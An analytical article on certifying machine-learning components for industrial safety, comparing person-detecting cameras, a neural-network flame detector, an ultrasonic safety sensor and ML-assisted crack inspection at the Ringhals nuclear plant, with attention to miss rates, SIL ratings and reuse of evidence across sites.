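The network can miss people who are partly hidden, for example by a box they are carrying. The three cameras are meant to reduce this problem. The network also misses people in unusual poses, because most training images show people standing or walking. The team chose motion detection to address this. The network can also miss people in unfamiliar clothing, such as a fire protection suit. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest adding images of such clothing to the training data, and Fraunhofer IKS also expects motion detection to help.

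Motion detection should catch a crouching worker who is still moving, but would probably miss one who is lying unconscious. It also reacts to the vehicles, so the software has to ignore the movement of recognised vehicles without ignoring a worker who walks close beside one. The study gives no results for workers close to vehicles, no miss rate for the cameras, network and motion detector together, and no false alarm rate. Kurzidem and colleagues leave evaluating the remedies to the next round of development.

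A certifier would need those figures, measured for each approach and with many different people. It would also need tests in real production halls, an assessment of the electronics, and a plan for monitoring the detector in use, which the study leaves out. The certifier would still have no finished standard for the network. IEC TS 62998-1, the specification the team used for its target, is only now becoming a full standard, and iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft. The researchers discussed the prototype with machine builders and TÜV representatives in Augsburg in late 2025. Fraunhofer IKS still describes the safety of AI components as an open issue and is asking certification authorities for feedback.

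Other projects could already reuse some of this work. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend keeping a library of conditions that can trigger failures. Such a library transfers better to other sites than a miss rate does, because a condition such as a worker crouching is worth testing in any factory hall.

### Invanta's camera

According to the Czech company Invanta, the certificate it announced in April 2025 rates its NeuraSafe camera at SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Neither Invanta nor Technický týdeník gives a certificate number or names the TÜV company that issued it. No copy of the certificate seems to be public, so its exact scope is unknown.

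It is therefore also unclear whether the rating covers what the network has learned. Brno Region describes Invanta's sensor as a small box with a camera and a computing unit that runs a neural network. According to Technický týdeník, AI distinguishes people from materials and carts, and the machine slows down or stops depending on which zone a person enters. Neither description mentions another device that would stop the machine if the network missed someone, so the safety function appears to depend on the network. But the assessor could have rated the electronics, the self-tests and the development process without limiting how many people the network may miss. A buyer should ask for the safety manual and check whether it gives a miss rate and the conditions under which it applies.

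IEC 61508 advises against AI at levels above SIL 1, so the assessment at SIL 1 may have been easier. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

By 2025 Invanta had also sold more than 70 units of an earlier product, NeuraSmart, which it now offers as a cheaper, complementary system. Customers use its sensors around presses, crushers and robot lines. CPI Worldwide's *Workplace safety at the Hrušovany plant is enhanced by AI technology* names one site, a Czech building material plant. Invanta doesn't appear to have published miss rates from any of these sites, so a new customer can't use the sites as evidence.

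Other AI cameras have largely conventional safety features. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* advertises a person-detecting camera for commercial vehicles and mobile machinery. The camera has a safety microcontroller, detects dirt on the lens, checks that the system is still running and sends its data over a link rated ASIL B. These features can reveal a crashed program or a dirty lens, but not when a working network has missed a person. The company doesn't name a certificate for the camera.

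### A flame detector certified in 2009

At most, NeuraSafe is the first AI camera in the world with this certification. Technický týdeník calls it the first AI sensor, but the American certifier FM Approvals certified a flame detector with a neural network in April 2009. That detector, the FL4000H from General Monitors, detects burning fuel in places such as oil plants.

In a flame detector diagram from MSA Safety (2024), software prepares the signals from four infrared sensors, a neural network classifies them, and the result goes to the alarm outputs, so the network is part of the safety function. *Optical flame detection using large-scale artificial neural networks* (Huseynov, Boger and colleagues, 2005) describes training such a network on the frequency patterns in infrared signals. According to General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors*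 (2009), the network's main advantage is that it ignores lightning, welding and reflected sunlight.

The current version of FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares the detector fit for use up to SIL 3 in safety functions that rarely have to act. It puts the average probability that the detector fails when a fire breaks out at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 42,000.

The certificate contains the figures needed to reproduce this result. Dangerous faults that the self-tests overlook occur at a rate of 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and last, on average, half of the 90 days between inspections, or 1,080 hours. Dangerous faults that the self-tests find occur at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and take 4 hours to repair:

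1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,080 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

The figure covers only equipment faults, not fires that a fully working network misclassifies as sunlight. This is consistent with the safety manual, which describes the reliability assessment as a prediction of failure rates at an average temperature of 40 °C. If the network missed 1 fire in 500, the detector would reduce the risk by a factor of less than 500, which is only in the SIL 2 range.

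FM Approvals' certificate covers the software part of IEC 61508 as well as hardware faults. PROCESS Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports a separate certificate under EN 54-10, a European standard for flame detectors. A buyer needs both kinds of evidence, because the first covers faults in the equipment and the second covers how well a working detector responds to flames.

Plants have been able to buy this learned component with the same certificate for 17 years. Its task is easier to transfer to new sites than person detection, because the network processes a few infrared signals and burning fuels emit similar radiation everywhere. A camera image contains no equally distinctive signal for identifying a person in unfamiliar clothes. The site still matters for the detector, and according to the manual, users should consider the field of view, the sensitivity range and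 the surroundings, and keep the detector's window clean.

### Sonair's sensor and the limits of a second device

Sonair's ultrasonic sensor has a higher rating than Invanta's camera, but there is no sign of a learned component in its safety path. According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the sensor sends out a pulse, then calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return and its direction from small differences in when the echo reaches several receivers. If any of the resulting points lie inside the protective zone, the sensor triggers the safety output.

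Ferrous Systems' *Delivering safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensing with Rust and Ferrocene* (2026) reports that Sonair wanted "deterministic and explainable algorithms suitable for safety assessment" for its 3D ultrasonic sensor. Ferrous Systems, which supplied software tools for the sensor, also says that systems based on cameras and AI lack a clear path to certification.

Sonair can state the sensor's abilities as object sizes, distances and angles. For example, *ADAR One* (2026) specifies that the sensor detects a torso at least 155 mm in diameter up to 3 metres away, at angles of up to 75 degrees. For a leg at least 70 mm in diameter, the limits are 2.5 metres and 60 degrees. An integrator can use these figures to plan a zone in any suitable hall. Porous materials reflect ultrasound poorly, so Sonair warns in the manual against relying on the sensor to detect sound-absorbing objects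 without validation.

The exida certificate covers software version 2.0.0, not the earlier versions that Sonair released from 2025. The next surveillance audit is due on 27 January 2027, a week after the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive under which exida issued the certificate.

The ultrasonic sensor can't do the job Fraunhofer IKS intends for its network, because the sensor reacts to any sufficiently large object in the zone, so a passing vehicle would stop the arm. Installing both devices doesn't solve this. The arm would still stop for every vehicle unless the network could cancel the sensor's stop signal whenever it detects one. But then a person whom the network misclassifies as a vehicle would have no protection, and the safety function would depend on the network again.

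In an interview with Machine Design, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, recommended keeping the certified safety channel independent of AI perception. This is sound safety advice, but it gives up some of the productivity that makes AI attractive. An integrator could let the network control the arm's speed only at distances where even full speed is safe, and rely on the certified sensor to stop the arm.

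More certificates for cameras may follow in Germany. The accident insurers' association DGUV (2026) has published a test principle for visual person detection systems on machines, valid from 1 February 2026. It covers systems that distinguish people from objects by their shape, and refers to a standard for the pedestrian dummies used in car tests. Using a published set of dummies makes results comparable, but a network could memorise the set. It is unclear whether any product has received a certificate under this principle.

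### Welds, gas bottles and aerial images

The French programme Confiance.ai tried out its engineering method and tools in its partners' applications. *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes three of these trials, none of which led to a certificate.

Renault wanted AI to check the welds on vehicle frames. It had already shown that this was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds. Partners in the Confiance.ai programme evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring in the first trial of the complete method. Confiance.ai doesn't report how often the system missed defective welds or whether the managers then agreed to rely on it.

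The managers had good reason to hesitate. Weld inspection is quality control and doesn't protect anyone by stopping a machine, but a critical weld that breaks on the road could injure people. The AI Act's new definition exempts quality control from the safety rules only in aspects unrelated to safety. Whether the inspection system counts as a safety component could therefore depend on which welds it checks and whether another test would catch a faulty weld.

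Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases, uses AI to count bottles for its inventory. Rain, snow and darkness caused errors. The company used generative AI to convert night images into daytime ones and processed the images to remove raindrops and snowflakes, without retraining the counting model. Confiance.ai reports that precision rose above 98%. If it means precision in the technical sense, more than 98% of the objects the system counted were bottles, but the figure doesn't show how many bottles the system missed. Confiance.ai may simply mean that the counts were accurate.

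Counting is not a safety function here, since a wrong count leads to a wrong inventory. The approach is still relevant to reuse because Air Liquide adapted the images to the model, much as an integrator might light a loading bay to match a detector's ODD. Adapting images would be risky for a person detector, however. A program that removes snowflakes or makes night images look like daytime ones could also remove or distort a person, so it would become part of the safety function and an assessor would have to test it too.

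Thales applied the method to a system that finds objects of interest in aerial images. It checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and evaluated and monitored performance. Confiance.ai describes these as first steps towards using a learned component in a critical system. Confiance.ai doesn't say what the system does with the objects it finds, so readers can't tell whether the system performs a safety function.

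### Cracks in a Swedish reactor

In 2025 a machine-learning component passed a formal approval procedure at the Ringhals nuclear power plant in Sweden. It helps inspectors look for cracks where metal tubes pass through the steel lid of a reactor. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), a probe records ultrasonic data at 60 to 80 openings in each lid, and an analyst needs about 90 minutes per opening, or 90 to 120 hours per lid. Laid out, the data would stretch for about four miles, and the signs of a problem might occupy a quarter of an inch.

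The American research organisation EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed a model that searches the data first. They trained it on recordings from cancelled or decommissioned components and added artificial flaws. In field trials, it marked about 3% of the data for closer inspection, or roughly 190 metres of the four miles. The developers then froze it, because they could not have qualified a model that kept changing.

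European plant operators already had a recommended practice for qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning, published by ENIQ (2021), a European network for nuclear inspection. In Sweden, inspectors first practise on metal test pieces with known flaws, then examine similar pieces without knowing where the flaws are. The model had to find every flaw in this blind test before the analysts could begin their part. It did, and all the analysts who took the test with its help passed.

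EPRI Journal doesn't give the number of flaws, so "100% detection" is less conclusive than it sounds. If there were 30, for example, finding all of them would only show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than about 1 in 10.

During the first inspection, the analysts checked all the data themselves because they didn't trust the model. After several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second inspection they relied on it from the start. The double check worked like shadow operation, but real flaws are so rare that the data from those few days may have contained few for the model to miss. The analysts can still look at all the data, but the model saves them time only if they don't.

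Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) stresses that people make the final decisions. The Swedish Qualification Centre approved the model for one kind of inspection, as part of a procedure that includes human experts. The model has no safety integrity level (SIL) and doesn't shut anything down, so it isn't a safety function under IEC 61508. A missed crack could still have serious consequences.

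### What carried over to a second site

| Case | Role of the learned part | Outside approval | Reuse elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IKS | Safety function | None | None reported |
| Invanta NeuraSafe | Safety function | SIL 1, scope not public | No results published |
| FL4000H flame detector | Safety function | SIL 3 for rare demands, EN 54-10 | Same certificate at any suitable plant |
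| Sonair | No learned part described | SIL 2, PL d | Same certificate at any suitable site |
| Renault | Quality control, possibly relevant to safety | None reported | None reported |
| Air Liquide | Inventory | None reported | None reported |
| Thales | Unclear | None reported | None reported |
| Ringhals | Aid to human inspectors | Qualification for one kind of inspection | American test pieces used in Sweden |

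The clearest documented reuse of evidence was at the Ringhals plant. EPRI had completed field trials at its members' plants in 2022 and 2023. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI shipped the American ones to Sweden, where the qualification body reviewed their technical details and accepted them. This spared the plant from making new ones, but the Swedish body still required its own blind test instead of relying on the earlier result.

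None of these cases includes a published miss rate from one site that an assessor then accepted at another without a new test. An experiment for the US nuclear regulator suggests why assessors should be reluctant to accept one. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant et al., 2025) describes a network trained on ultrasonic data from a steel plate containing saw cuts. On a steel pipe section with saw cuts and fatigue cracks, the network recognised 262 of 270 flawed samples and raised no false alarms. On another steel pipe section, which had only fatigue cracks, it recognised none of the 128 flawed samples. Its accuracy there was still 73%, because it correctly classified all 352 samples without a flaw.

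The network may have failed because its training data lacked cracks, although it had performed well on the first pipe, which also contained cracks. An assessor who knew only that first result would have had little reason to expect the failure.

Elen and colleagues also tested a pretrained commercial model from Trueflaw on welds between different metals, a different task from Ringhals. They collected the test data the same way as the model's training data. The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, and more than half of its indications were false. A newer version in June 2025 found all the flaws but raised more false alarms. The researchers next plan to retrain models for these welds to find out whether individual sites need their own requirements.
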